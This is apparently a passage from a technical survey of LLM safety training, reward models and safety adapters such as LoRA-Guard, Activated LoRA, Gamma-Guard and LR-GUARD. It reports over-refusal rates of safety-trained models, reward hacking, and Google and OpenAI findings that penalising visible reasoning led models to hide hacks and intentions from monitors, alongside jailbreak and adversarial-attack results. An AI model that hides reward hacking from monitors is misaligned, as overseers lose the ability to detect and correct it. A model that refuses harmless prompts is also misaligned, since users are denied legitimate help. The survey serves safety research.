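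The table's template column gives the average drop in safety, in percentage points, when the researchers removed the template. The last column gives the average score on four tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge.

| Model and training | Harmful prompts resisted | Harmless prompts refused | Fall without template | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 7B, plain GRPO | 99.9% | 74.3% | 6.5 | 63.9% |
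| Same model, DeShortcut-Align | 97.1% | 31.0% | 3.6 | 65.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 14B, plain GRPO | 99.5% | 42.3% | 11.7 | 73.9% |
| Same model, DeShortcut-Align | 95.0% | 20.3% | 3.7 | 76.6% |
| Qwen3 4B, plain GRPO | 99.6% | 34.0% | 13.5 | 77.7% |
| Same model, DeShortcut-Align | 98.3% | 18.7% | 5.4 | 78.5% |

Over-refusal fell by roughly half or more in each case, while safety fell by one to five points, but over-refusal is still a serious problem. Before any safety training, the 7B model refused only 1.7% of the harmless prompts, although it also resisted only 46.4% of the harmful ones.

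Without the added harmless prompts in the method, the 7B model refused 70.0% of harmless requests, but its safety fell by only 2.6 points when the template was missing. With those prompts but without the template training, it refused 28.7% of harmless requests, but its safety fell by 12.9 points when the template was missing. Excessive refusal and dependence on the template therefore need separate tests and remedies. Deployed models nearly always run with a template, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave it out.

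### One intent in several formats

Wang and colleagues studied a related weakness, in which a model handles a harmful request correctly in one format but not in another. For each request, they wrote a group of prompts. Some used formats that a simple program can grade, such as multiple choice. The rest were open-ended, often with the request wrapped in a jailbreak, and needed a model to grade them.

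The obvious remedy is to penalise any difference in average reward between formats. But training can also close the gap by making the model worse at the format it handles well. Wang and colleagues instead treated the checkable format as a fixed anchor and added the penalty

(R_open − R_anchor)²

where each R is the negative of the average reward. The algorithm treats R_anchor as a constant when it calculates the update, so this term can't lower performance on the anchor. If open-ended answers earn less than the anchor, the penalty strengthens the push towards high-scoring answers. If they earn more, which may mean that the policy is exploiting the judge, the penalty pushes back. This comparison makes sense only if both rewards are on the same scale.

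The table shows results on new safety prompts, which the researchers generated with different models and procedures from those used for the training prompts. A model counted as consistent only if it got every version of a request right.

| Model | Single prompts correct | Whole groups correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, chat version | 85.1% | 26.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B with GRPO | 73.0% | 13.7% |
| GRPO with the two-way penalty | 62.3% | 8.8% |
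| GRPO with the anchored penalty | 88.2% | 60.8% |

The gap between per-prompt and whole-group accuracy is the most useful result for anyone testing a safety score. A model that is right on 85% of prompts would get all eight prompts in a group right only 27% of the time if its errors were independent. An attacker needs only one version that works, so whole-group accuracy is closer to the risk a developer cares about. The comparison with GPT-5.2 is less informative because the Qwen models were trained on these formats.

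The anchor also helped in the test with the refusal-phrase rule. The policy again earned nearly full reward from the rule, but this time its answers also became much safer, according to the independent judge. The penalty's effect was probably indirect, because it can't distinguish a good open-ended answer from an empty apology. It likely weakened the reward for stock apologies, which left more influence to the checkable prompts, whose grades were still reliable. Mixing some checkable prompts into training therefore looks like an easy way to protect against a faulty scorer, at least for requests that a developer can put in that format.

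### Scoring the reasoning as well as the answer

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a reward model can score both, and researchers disagree about what to reward in the reasoning. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, rewarded harmful reasoning. Their method, SEAR, trains the model to think through how it might comply and then give a safe answer. They argue that a model that refuses at the first alarming word never works out whether the request is dangerous.

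On harmful prompts, a moderation service scored the reasoning and the answer for harm. The reward for the reasoning was its harm score, capped at 0.3, and the reward for the answer was 1 minus its harm score. On harmless prompts, the reward depended only on helpfulness. Kim and Kumar started from a 1.5B model that had been through TARS's fine-tuning stage, and they needed three attempts to make the rewards work together.

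They began by adding the two rewards and applying the total to every token. Answer safety soon reached its maximum, and the reasoning reward then dominated. The reasoning grew steadily more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and answers to those prompts became less helpful. Next they skipped any response whose answer was already fully safe. The reasoning became less harmful, which was the opposite of what they wanted. This happened because safe reasoning and safe answers tend to occur together in the starting model. Helpfulness fell again.

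In the version that worked, the reasoning reward affected only the reasoning tokens and the answer reward only the answer tokens. The curve for answer safety looked much the same in all three attempts, and the failures were visible only in the curves for helpfulness and for harm in the reasoning.

Kim and Kumar combined resistance to jailbreaks and compliance with harmless prompts into one score. SEAR reached 0.930, compared with 0.910 for the added rewards and 0.892 for rewarding the answer alone. These differences are modest, and the score is a quadratic mean, √((a² + b²)/2), which is higher for uneven rates than for even rates with the same average. Rates of 1.0 and 0.8 score 0.906, slightly more than two rates of 0.9. In another test, an attacker supplied harmful opening sentences for the reasoning. SEAR's answers to one set of prompts scored 0.901 for safety, compared with 0.869 for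 rewarding the answer alone. However, the moderation service that scored these answers also supplied the training reward.

Zhou and colleagues did the reverse and rewarded safe reasoning. They were concerned about models that reason towards helping with a harmful request but then give a safe answer, which they call deceptive safety alignment. To measure it, they counted responses in which either the reasoning or the answer was safe, but not both. They classed reasoning as safe if the model recognised the harm and acted on it in at least one sentence, or if a guard model rated the whole text safe.

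On StrongREJECT prompts, the share of mismatched responses ranged from 0% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to 26.2% for a 14B DeepSeek model. When an attacker supplied the start of the reasoning, the share rose from 2.6% to 33.2% for an 8B DeepSeek model but fell slightly for the 14B model.

The full reward on harmful prompts was

½ · R_reasoning · (1 − k/N) + ½ · R_answer

where each R is a guard model's probability that the text is safe, N is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and k is the number of sentences before the first one that recognises the harm. If that recognition comes in the sixth of 20 sentences, k is 5 and the multiplier is 0.75. If it never comes, the reasoning earns nothing.

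Zhou and colleagues tested the parts of this reward separately on the 8B model, with attacker-supplied openings:

| Part rewarded | Reasoning recognises harm | Answer is safe | Reasoning and answer agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.8% | 99.4% | 70.9% |
| Safety of the whole reasoning | 64.2% | 99.4% | 84.4% |
| Early recognition of harm | 71.6% | 93.3% | 81.5% |
| All three combined | 75.1% | 97.4% | 85.3% |

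Scoring the whole reasoning with a guard model brought most of the gain in agreement. Surprisingly, answers stayed just as safe even though they weren't scored themselves. The extra term mostly increased explicit recognition of harm, but that gain is harder to interpret because the same judge rewarded sentences that recognized harm in training and counted them in the test. A policy could get the full multiplier by opening with a stock sentence about the dangers of the request.

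Both teams reported a better balance between safety and helpfulness than with answer-only training, although their rewards pushed the reasoning in opposite directions. Neither team compared the two methods on the same model. The direction of the reward may matter less than the rest of each method, including how it rewards answers to harmless prompts.

### Google's accidental penalty

Scoring a model's reasoning carries another risk if developers also read that reasoning to monitor the model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task properly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, which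 *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes on the forum LessWrong.

During training with a penalty on visible reasoning, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks rose in proportion to these signs, there were about 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number of unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run without the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

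This result may not apply to Zhou and colleagues' method, because the rewards differed. In Google's run, a hack could still earn reward, so the policy did best by hacking without writing about it. In Zhou and colleagues' training, a harmful answer scored badly whatever the reasoning contained, so both parts of the reward favoured the same behaviour. Their method also rewarded the model for recognising harm, so it gained nothing by leaving that out, whereas Google's policy could avoid a penalty by not mentioning a hack.

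The measurements also differ. Google could compare the reasoning with separate evidence in the finished solutions, while Zhou and colleagues compared it with the answer. The reasoning and the answer could both look safe even if the written reasoning had little influence on what the model did. The comparison by Zhou and colleagues therefore doesn't show whether a monitor could still use the reasoning to detect behaviour that the answer-scoring model misses.

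The amount of training may also matter. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, reports that adding a monitor of the agents' reasoning to the reward made them more capable and better aligned when optimisation was light. Under heavier optimisation, the agents learned to hide their intentions and kept cheating. Zhou and colleagues trained on only 2,000 prompts, so their gains might not last in a much longer run. Until someone tests that, a developer who relies on reading the reasoning to catch misbehaviour has good reason to keep the reasoning out of the reward, as Google says it does.

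### A test sequence for a safety reward model

The thresholds below depend on the application, and a developer should set them before looking at the results.

1. Measure accuracy on held-out pairs in each harm category. Reject the model if the lower end of the margin of error falls below the minimum in any category that matters.
2. Run the matched, reworded, apology and padding tests. Reject the model if an apology or a change of format often turns an unsafe verdict into a safe one. If the score will be combined with a helpfulness score, check its calibration as well.
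3. Sample 64 answers to each of a few hundred prompts from the current policy, keep the one with the highest combined reward, and have people label it. This imitates reinforcement learning at little cost, with a KL distance of at most ln 64 − 63/64, or about 3.2. Reject the model if the chosen answers are less safe than randomly chosen ones, or if they refuse more harmless prompts.
4. Train a policy briefly and plot the four curves, with a judge that played no part in training. Stop if the reward and the judge move apart or if refusals of harmless prompts climb.
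5. Have people read the highest-scoring answers from the end of the pilot run. If they find a new exploit, label examples of it, retrain the reward model and start again from the first step. Accept the model only for runs that stay within about the same KL distance as the pilot, and repeat the last two steps before going further.

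## Attaching an adapter that detects harmful text

A detection adapter scores each prompt or answer while people are using the chat model, and the application can then block the text or pass it to a human reviewer. Developers use a safety reward model during training, by contrast, and can discard it afterwards. A separate guard model can also detect harmful text, but a large one repeats much of the processing that the chat model has to do anyway. A detection adapter instead builds on the chat model's own weights or on what it has just computed.

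### Building a detector

1. Choose what the adapter reads. A check on the prompt can stop a request before the model writes anything, but it can't show whether the answer would have been harmful. A check on the answer can, though a reply such as "Yes, that would work" means little without the question, so many detectors read both together. The training labels have to describe the same text that the detector will read.
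2. Choose where it attaches. A LoRA sits inside the model, while a side network runs next to it and reads its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. This choice largely determines the running cost.
3. Choose the output head. A new linear layer can turn the network's final state into a single harm score, with further outputs for categories of harm. Alternatively, the developer can keep the next-token head, add a question such as "Is the prompt harmful?", and use P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)) as the score.
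4. Train only the adapter and any new head on labelled examples. The examples should resemble what users will send, including harmless text with alarming words.
5. Set the threshold on data that played no part in training. Suppose the application can tolerate false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts. The developer scores 10,000 harmless prompts from real traffic and picks the threshold that only 100 of them exceed, then measures how many harmful prompts it catches. A new base model can shift the scores, so this step may need repeating.

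A default threshold of 0.5 is often a poor choice. Developers commonly weight the training examples so that the harmful and harmless groups count equally. A score of 0.5 then means that a text is as typical of one group as of the other. If one prompt in a hundred is harmful in practice, a prompt with that score has about a 1% chance of being harmful.

### LoRA-Guard's two paths

At Samsung, Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-Guard*, built a detector for phones and other devices without enough memory for a second model. They attached a rank-32 LoRA to three small Llama chat models, in the query and key matrices, which control how much attention each token pays to earlier ones. The LoRA stays separate from the base weights, so text can take either of two paths:

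- To write an answer, the application switches the LoRA off and uses the ordinary next-token head. This is exactly the original chat model, so the detector can't make its answers worse.
- To classify text, the application switches the LoRA on and uses a new linear head. One output gives the overall verdict and 14 others correspond to the BeaverTails harm categories.

The researchers trained the LoRA and the new head on BeaverTails-30k, a smaller release of BeaverTails with 30,207 labelled prompt-answer pairs. They kept 3,021 of the pairs for testing. Half of the loss came from the overall verdict and half from the categories.

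The table gives AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall. Random guessing would score a little over 0.5 here, because slightly more than half of the pairs are harmful. The last two columns use a threshold of 0.5.

| Detector | Extra parameters | AUPRC | Harmful pairs caught | Harmless pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA-Guard on Llama 3.2 1B | 3 million | 0.94 | 85% | 16% |
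| LoRA-Guard on Llama 3.2 3B | 9 million | 0.95 | 82% | 11% |
| LoRA-Guard on Llama 3.1 8B | 10 million | 0.95 | 88% | 15% |
| New head only, Llama 3.1 8B | 57,000 | 0.93 | 91% | 30% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 1 billion | 0.88 | 49% | 3% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 8 billion | 0.89 | 52% | 3% |

Elesedy and colleagues report that the adapter needs 100 to 1,000 times fewer extra parameters. For the 8B models, it needs about 800 times fewer. The LoRA itself is useful, since training the head alone produced twice as many false alarms on the 8B model and caught only slightly more harmful pairs. Asking the 8B chat model whether a text was harmful worked much worse and flagged 71% of harmless pairs.

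The comparison with Llama Guard 3 favours LoRA-Guard because only LoRA-Guard was trained on BeaverTails. BeaverTails also has a low threshold for labelling something unsafe, which helps explain why Llama Guard 3 missed half of the harmful pairs. A fairer comparison is with Llama Guard 2 8B, fully fine-tuned on BeaverTails. LoRA-Guard performed about as well as that model, although the two used different splits of the data.

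The category outputs were less reliable than the overall verdict. On the 8B model, AUPRC was 0.87 for privacy violations but 0.32 for terrorism and 0.24 for misinformation. Rare categories tend to score lower on this measure, so these figures exaggerate the differences. Even so, a detector that works well overall may not reliably identify the type of harm.

### LoRA-Guard on unfamiliar data

Elesedy and colleagues also tested the detectors, without retraining, on 1,680 prompts that OpenAI published for evaluating moderation systems. LoRA-Guard on the 8B model had an AUPRC of 0.86, compared with 0.94 for Llama Guard 3 8B. It caught 56% of harmful prompts and reportedly flagged 51% of harmless ones, while Llama Guard 3 caught 79% and flagged 17%. The researchers blame the low bar for harm in BeaverTails.

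LoRA-Guard's reported false-alarm rate of 51% may be wrong, however. Llama Guard 3's figures imply that about 61% of the test prompts were harmful. With that mix, LoRA-Guard's reported precision of 0.83 and recall of 0.56 would give a false-alarm rate of about 18%. A rate of 51% would require about 82% of the prompts to be harmful. LoRA-Guard still did worse than Llama Guard 3 on unfamiliar prompts, but it is uncertain how much their false-alarm rates differ.

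Every detector did badly on ToxicChat, a set of conversations from a public chatbot demo. The 8B LoRA-Guard scored 0.36 and Llama Guard 3 8B scored 0.32, while OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.63. Many of the conversations pair an unsafe prompt with a refusal, which is hard to classify for a detector trained to judge the whole exchange. But scoring the prompts alone helped only slightly, so this mismatch in labels isn't the main cause of the low scores.

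LoRA-Guard also has a fixed list of harm categories. A developer who changes the list has to retrain the adapter, whereas some guard models accept a new list in their instructions.

### Memory and computation

LoRA-Guard's main benefit is that it saves memory. At 16 bits per parameter, the detector for the 8B model takes up about 20 megabytes, compared with about 16 gigabytes for a separate 8B guard model. A phone may not have enough memory for a detector unless it is this small.

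It doesn't save nearly as much computation. A LoRA in the first layer changes that layer's output, and therefore the input to every later layer. As Krishna and colleagues point out, this means the application can't reuse anything the chat model computed while writing its answer. It has to run the text through the whole model again with the LoRA switched on, which takes about as much computation as running a separate guard model of the same size. The total delay is usually less than double what it would be without the check, because a model can process existing text all at once but has to write new text one token at a time.

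Two ways to avoid this second pass are to keep the LoRA switched off until the model has processed the text, and to read the base model's activations from outside without changing them.

### Switching the LoRA on late

When a model processes a token, each attention layer computes a key and a value for it, which later tokens use to look up information. Serving software stores these in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. An ordinary LoRA needs its own keys and values for the entire conversation, so it can't reuse the base model's cache.

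At IBM, Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025), in *Activated LoRA*, applied the correction only from a chosen point in the text. If W is the base model's key matrix, Δ is the LoRA correction and x is a token's internal state, then the key is

xW for tokens before the activation point

x(W + Δ) for tokens from that point onwards

Queries and values work the same way. A developer appends a short instruction to give a verdict, and the LoRA activates at the start of that instruction. All computation before that point is identical to the base model's, so the adapter can use the existing cache.

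Suppose a conversation has 4,000 tokens, and the instruction and verdict add 20. An ordinary LoRA detector processes all 4,020 tokens, while an activated one processes only the 20 added tokens. Greenewald and colleagues found that calls to an activated evaluator were up to 35 times faster than calls to an ordinary LoRA, depending on model size and prompt length.

The cache is useful in three ways for safety checks:

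- An adapter can check a finished answer using the cache that the base model built while writing it.
- An adapter can check a prompt first, and the base model can then reuse that cache to write its answer.
- Several adapters, such as one for violence and one for privacy, can share a single cache. The advantage over ordinary LoRA is greatest here, because ordinary adapters would each need a full pass.

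Activated LoRA therefore removes most of the second pass for a LoRA detector, if the check runs on the same system as the chat model while the cache still exists. The serving software must also support it. vLLM, a widely used serving program, normally labels cached blocks with the adapter that produced them so that no other adapter can use them. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025) describes a version that drops this label for activated adapters, so the base model and the adapters can use each other's blocks. Hugging Face's PEFT library, a common tool for training adapters, also supports the method.

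An activated LoRA may be less accurate than an ordinary LoRA because it has to work with the base model's stored representation of the conversation, whereas an ordinary LoRA can change that representation to make signs of harm easier to detect. Greenewald and colleagues found that activated LoRAs sometimes needed a higher rank for this reason, although they never used a rank above 32. They report accuracy comparable to ordinary LoRA on general fine-tuning tasks and on practical tasks such as checks in document-search systems. Detecting disguised harm might depend more on how the model represents the conversation than these tasks do, so a developer should compare the two on safety data before switching.

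### Reading the base model from outside

Krishna and colleagues, at Apple, took the other route with their Disentangled Safety Adapters. They tested three designs as detectors (they also built versions that change the model's answers):

- A linear probe is a logistic regression on the activations from one layer. It multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. The researchers tried several layers and kept the best.
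- Bottleneck layers run beside the base model and take in its activations at every layer. Each one squeezes them down to 32 numbers, applies a non-linear function and expands them again, so the detector can combine signals in ways that a probe cannot.
- A ladder side network is a miniature copy of the base model, with internal states one-sixteenth as wide and half as many attention heads. It also takes in the base model's activations at every layer.

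The ladder network is harder to train from random weights than the others, so the researchers first trained it to imitate the base model's predictions. This took one and a half to two days on eight A100 chips. Training it to detect harm then took a few hours.

They compared these detectors with two kinds of separate guard model. The small guard had the same miniature design as the ladder network but no access to the base model's activations. The full-size guard was the base model with an ordinary rank-32 LoRA. The four base models were Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, a Mistral model, and a model from Google's Gemma family.

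Each cell in the table gives the range of AUROC across the four base models. ToxiGen tests for hate speech, AEGIS2.0 for unsafe prompts, BeaverTails for unsafe answers, and SummEdits for factual errors in summaries, a form of hallucination. The computation figures are for Qwen 7B and a 500-token text.

| Detector | Extra computation | ToxiGen | AEGIS2.0 | BeaverTails | SummEdits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
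| Small separate guard | About the same as the ladder | 0.92 | 0.89–0.90 | 0.89–0.90 | 0.59–0.62 |
| Linear probe | Under 0.01% | 0.96–0.98 | 0.88–0.92 | 0.85–0.91 | 0.62–0.83 |
| Bottleneck layers | 0.18% | 0.96–0.98 | 0.91–0.92 | 0.90–0.91 | 0.72–0.83 |
| Ladder side network | 0.77% | 0.98–0.99 | 0.93–0.94 | 0.92–0.93 | 0.88–0.90 |
| Full-size separate guard | 100% | 0.96–0.99 | 0.90–0.94 | 0.91–0.94 | 0.88–0.93 |

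The small guard and the ladder network are about the same size, so the difference in their scores shows how much the base model's activations contribute. That difference is only a few hundredths for harmful prompts and answers but nearly 0.3 for factual errors, where the small guard did little better than guessing. Spotting a factual error means comparing a summary with its source, and a network this small apparently can't do that without the base model's activations.

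The ladder network came close to the full-size guard but didn't always match it. For factual errors, both scored 0.88 on the two Qwen models, but the full-size guard scored higher on Mistral (0.92 to 0.90) and Gemma (0.93 to 0.89). On the other three datasets, the ladder was slightly ahead on the Qwen models and slightly behind on Mistral and Gemma. Some of these differences may be noise, since the ToxiGen test set has only 452 statements and training was unstable on Mistral and Gemma. The researchers ran each Mistral and Gemma experiment three times and kept the version that did best on validation data.

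A linear probe is a sensible first attempt at detecting ordinary harmful text. On the Qwen models it scored within 0.03 of the ladder network on all three harm datasets, and it takes almost no compute to train or run. The ladder network is worth the extra engineering mainly where the probe does poorly, as it did on BeaverTails with Mistral (0.85 against the ladder network's 0.93).

The ladder network added about 5% to the running time, which is more than its share of the computation suggests, partly because the researchers hadn't optimised the code. This is still far less than a second full pass would add.

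The side networks were trained and tested on the same datasets, so these results don't show whether their performance would drop on unfamiliar data as much as LoRA-Guard's did. The researchers also made ToxiGen easier by leaving out statements that human raters had placed in the middle of the toxicity scale. A developer would still have to measure false alarms at the chosen threshold.

### Resisting adversarial wording

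A detector can do well on ordinary text and still fail when an attacker adds a string of nonsense or swaps a few words. Gamma-Guard is an adapter that developers attach to a guard model, rather than a chat model, to make it harder to fool. Its designers, Lv, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Gamma-Guard*, first looked for the point at which such attacks take effect. They converted Llama Guard's internal state at each layer into probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe". In their examples, attacked and original texts gave nearly the same probabilities up to layer 27 of 32 and then diverged. But the attack had already shifted the token embeddings, the numbers that represent the words before the first layer, so Lv and colleagues placed the main correction there:

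x̃ = x + γ · W₂ ReLU(W₁x)

Here x is a token's embedding, W₁ shrinks it from 4,096 numbers to 512, ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and W₂ expands the result back to 4,096. The scale γ starts at almost zero, so the guard initially behaves as it did before. Other small corrections adjust the attention scores in some layers, and a filter smooths the internal states in the first few. The researchers report that these additions increase the guard's parameters by less than 0.1% and its running time by about 2%.

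The adapter was trained on 300 ordinary texts and 300 attacked ones, then tested against 12 attacks. The table shows average accuracy for Llama Guard 3 8B. AdvBench is a set of harmful requests that researchers often use to test attacks.

| Dataset | Attacked text, no adapter | Attacked text, with adapter | Original text, with adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 3% | 94% | 92% |
| XSTest | 2% | 92% | 92% |
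| AdvBench | 22% | 87% | 92% |

According to the paper's text, the unmodified guard scored 3% or less throughout, but its individual AdvBench results average 22%. A rebuilt version of STShield, an earlier defence, reached about 70% on each dataset. On five of the BeaverTails attacks, the embedding correction alone gave 58–72% accuracy, and adding an attention correction at every fifth layer raised this to 94–98%.

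The improvement is large, but the test data closely resembled the training data. The 600 training examples came from the same three datasets as the test and included the same broad types of attack: added suffixes, substituted words and rewritten sentences. Sentence rewriting was still the hardest to resist, and accuracy fell to 66% for one such attack on AdvBench. A tougher test would let the attacker search for new wording that gets past the guard with the adapter attached.

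With the adapter, accuracy on original text fell from 100% to 92%. Llama Guard 3 was bound to score 100% without it, because Lv and colleagues kept a label only when Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's moderation service and human reviewers all agreed on it. The guard with the adapter therefore misclassified 8% of the texts it had previously classified correctly. Accuracy doesn't show whether these errors were missed harms or false alarms. If most were false alarms, the adapter could make the guard considerably worse for ordinary users.

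### Reasoning without writing it out

Some guard models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. This can help with ambiguous prompts, but it's slow. ARBITER, for example, writes the strongest harmless reading of a prompt, then the strongest harmful reading, and compares them. It took 9.8 seconds per prompt on an H100 chip.

Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) at the University of Arizona presented LR-GUARD in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*. LR-GUARD replaces the written reasoning with 32 special tokens at the end of the prompt. Eight stand for the harmless reading, eight for the harmful one and 16 for comparing the two. The model processes these tokens and the prompt in one pass, then writes only a verdict and a list of the unsafe phrases.

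LR-GUARD adds two LoRA adapters to a frozen Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The guard adapter produces the verdict. It is trained to predict the correct labels and to make its internal states at the special tokens resemble ARBITER's states at the matching stages of reasoning. When ARBITER is wrong about a training prompt, the method ignores ARBITER's comparison and verdict and gives less weight to its two readings. The second adapter is trained to reconstruct ARBITER's written reasoning from the guard's cached states. It runs only after the verdict, when someone asks for an explanation, so it can't affect the verdict.

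The table gives F1 on unsafe prompts, with ARBITER first and LR-GUARD second. Each row is a different training set.

| Trained on | Tested on AEGIS2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 87.2 / 88.0 | 84.2 / 82.9 | 71.8 / 70.4 |
| WildGuardMix | 81.9 / 82.3 | 89.1 / 88.9 | 68.0 / 69.3 |
| ToxicChat | 78.9 / 79.4 | 73.4 / 73.8 | 82.3 / 83.7 |

LR-GUARD was about as accurate as its teacher and 19.4 times faster, at 0.51 seconds per prompt. It spent most of that time writing the list of phrases, and giving only a verdict took 0.07 seconds. When it also reconstructed the reasoning, it took 2.8 seconds and was still 3.5 times faster. When it processed 50 prompts at a time without reconstruction, it was 10.9 times faster. These speedups are relative to a guard that writes long explanations, so they don't show that LR-GUARD is faster than a plain detector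 such as LoRA-Guard, which writes nothing.

LR-GUARD checks only prompts, so it can't catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question. It also applies its training set's definition of harm to new data. The version trained on WildGuardMix flagged 40% of harmless prompts in AEGIS2.0, and the version trained on ToxicChat missed 37% of harmful ones in WildGuardMix. LR-GUARD flagged only 4% of harmless prompts in XSTest, so the errors probably come less from alarming words than from differences in how the datasets define harm.

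The reconstructed reasoning is less dependable than the verdict. One annotator compared it with ARBITER's original reasoning on 100 prompts and found that all three stages kept their meaning in 72 of them. In 15, the conclusion of the reconstructed comparison differed from LR-GUARD's own verdict.

Islam and colleagues found that the special tokens influence the verdict. When they replaced the internal states at those tokens with states from a prompt that had the opposite label, the guard generally became less confident in the right answer. But the reconstruction adapter learns to reproduce what ARBITER would have written, which may differ from what led LR-GUARD to its decision. The adapter's text could help a reviewer see why a prompt is ambiguous, but it would be weak evidence in a dispute over why the system blocked someone.

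## Attaching an adapter that changes the model's answers

A detector lets an application block a harmful answer, but the user then gets a stock message or nothing. A response adapter can instead produce a refusal that gives reasons, or a safer answer. The simplest kind is a LoRA that developers train on safe answers and leave on for every prompt. Other designs add a gate, a small detector that controls when the adapter acts or how strongly.

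### A safety LoRA that is always on

To build one, developers collect harmful prompts with safe answers and train a LoRA on them, usually by supervised fine-tuning or DPO.

*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe answers and no ordinary prompts. The table shows each model before and after supervised fine-tuning. WildJailbreak is a collection of disguised harmful requests, and MT-Bench scores conversation out of 10. MMLU is a large multiple-choice exam, and MATH-500 tests mathematics.

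| Model | Attack success, WildJailbreak | MT-Bench | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 40.1% → 7.8% | 7.65 → 7.64 | 70.4% → 69.5% | 71.2% → 70.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.3% → 0.5% | 7.43 → 7.31 | 54.5% → 53.5% | 45.8% → 45.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.7% → 7.2% | 6.55 → 6.20 | 56.8% → 53.4% | 10.0% → 12.6% |

Attacks became much less successful, and general ability barely fell on Qwen and Llama, though it fell more on Mistral. Training the LoRA with DPO instead preserved slightly more ability on most tests but left attack success at 29.4% on Qwen and 11.2% on Llama. Mou and colleagues attribute the small losses to the LoRA's correction lying mostly at right angles to the main directions in the base weights.

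They also trained the LoRA in three rounds, adding new types of jailbreak each time, as a developer might after successive red-team exercises. On Qwen, the attack success rate fell to 32.6%, then 21.7%, then 14.6%. Training on all the types at once had lowered it to 7.8%, so a developer who patches a model this way may want to retrain occasionally on all the types together.

None of these tests measures over-refusal, the most likely side effect of training only on refusals. An always-on LoRA can alter any answer, because it adds (α/r)BAh to a layer's output for every internal state h that the layer processes. The addition is zero only if Ah is zero, meaning h has no component along any of the r directions that A responds to. Training on harmful prompts does nothing to make Ah zero for harmless ones. A question about killing a Python process probably also produces internal states similar to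 those for a question about killing a person.

Ma, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeRI*, measured the effect in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They trained a safety LoRA for use with a gate, then tested it without the gate, so it was always on. This cut the share of XSTest prompts that Qwen3.5-9B handled correctly from 90.5% to 81.3%, and its average on three general tests from 67.9 to 60.4. The 2B model's average on the general tests fell from 61.1 to 44.8.

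An ordinary safety LoRA would probably cause smaller losses than these, since this one was trained only to interrupt answers that were about to turn harmful. These results and those from Mou and colleagues suggest that the damage depends heavily on how developers train the LoRA.

### Blending two sets of logits

Krishna and colleagues also built versions of their Disentangled Safety Adapters that change answers. These act on the base model's logits, the scores that it gives each possible next token. The next-token probabilities are

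softmax[λ · z_base + (1 − λ) · z_adapter]

where z_base and z_adapter are the two sets of logits, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the base model. The softmax function exponentiates the blended scores and scales them to add up to 1.

Suppose an answer can start only with "Sure" or "Sorry". The base model gives these words logits of 3 and 1, and the adapter gives them 0 and 4. At λ = 1, only the base model's logits are used, and the probability of "Sure" is 0.88. At λ = 0.5, the blended logits are 1.5 and 2.5, and the probability falls to 0.27. At λ = 0, only the adapter's logits are used, and the probability is 0.02. The two words are equally likely at λ = 2/3, where the base model has twice the adapter's weight.

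The method comes from *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024), which blends the logits of a model before and after alignment training. A developer can then try different strengths of alignment without retraining. If the aligned model is the best policy from the DPO derivation, proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β), then blending its log-probabilities with the starting model's gives

π_ref · exp((1 − λ)r/β), up to a constant

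which is the best policy for a drift charge of β/(1 − λ). At λ = 0.5, a model trained with β at 0.1 therefore behaves roughly as if β had been 0.2. The match is exact for the probabilities of whole answers but only approximate when the blending happens one token at a time.

Running two full models doubles the decoding time and memory. Krishna and colleagues avoid most of that overhead because their adapters reuse the base model's activations, so one pass produces both sets of logits.

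### Three adapter designs

Writing text is harder than classifying it, and the researchers needed three attempts to find a design that did it well:

- The ladder network is the miniature side network that worked best as a detector. Here it predicts the next token itself. The researchers trained it with λ at 0, so the base model's logits contributed nothing.
- The improved ladder network learns a correction to the base model's logits, with λ at 0.5 during training. It also has an attention layer for looking up information in the base model's activations.
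- The duplicate-layer adapter copies the base model's last two layers and trains a LoRA on the copies. It shares all the earlier computation and starts out writing exactly like the base model.

The ladder networks add less than 1% to the computation and the duplicate-layer adapter about 6%.

The original ladder network wrote poorly because it had to choose every word itself, and a network that small can't imitate the base model perfectly. Its low harm score on StrongREJECT was partly due to answers too poor to be useful, so a developer who looked only at that score could mistake bad writing for safety.

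Krishna and colleagues did the safety training with DPO on Anthropic's public comparisons of helpful and harmless answers, starting from Zephyr-7B, which had no explicit safety training. An always-on LoRA cut the model's StrongREJECT score by 93% and kept 90% of its MT-Bench score. The duplicate-layer adapter came close, cutting the StrongREJECT score by 86% and keeping 92% of the MT-Bench score. The improved ladder network cut the StrongREJECT score by only 45% at its best setting, λ = 0.4, while keeping 91% of the MT-Bench score. Lowering λ further quickly damaged the model's writing.

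### Switching the adapter on with a detector

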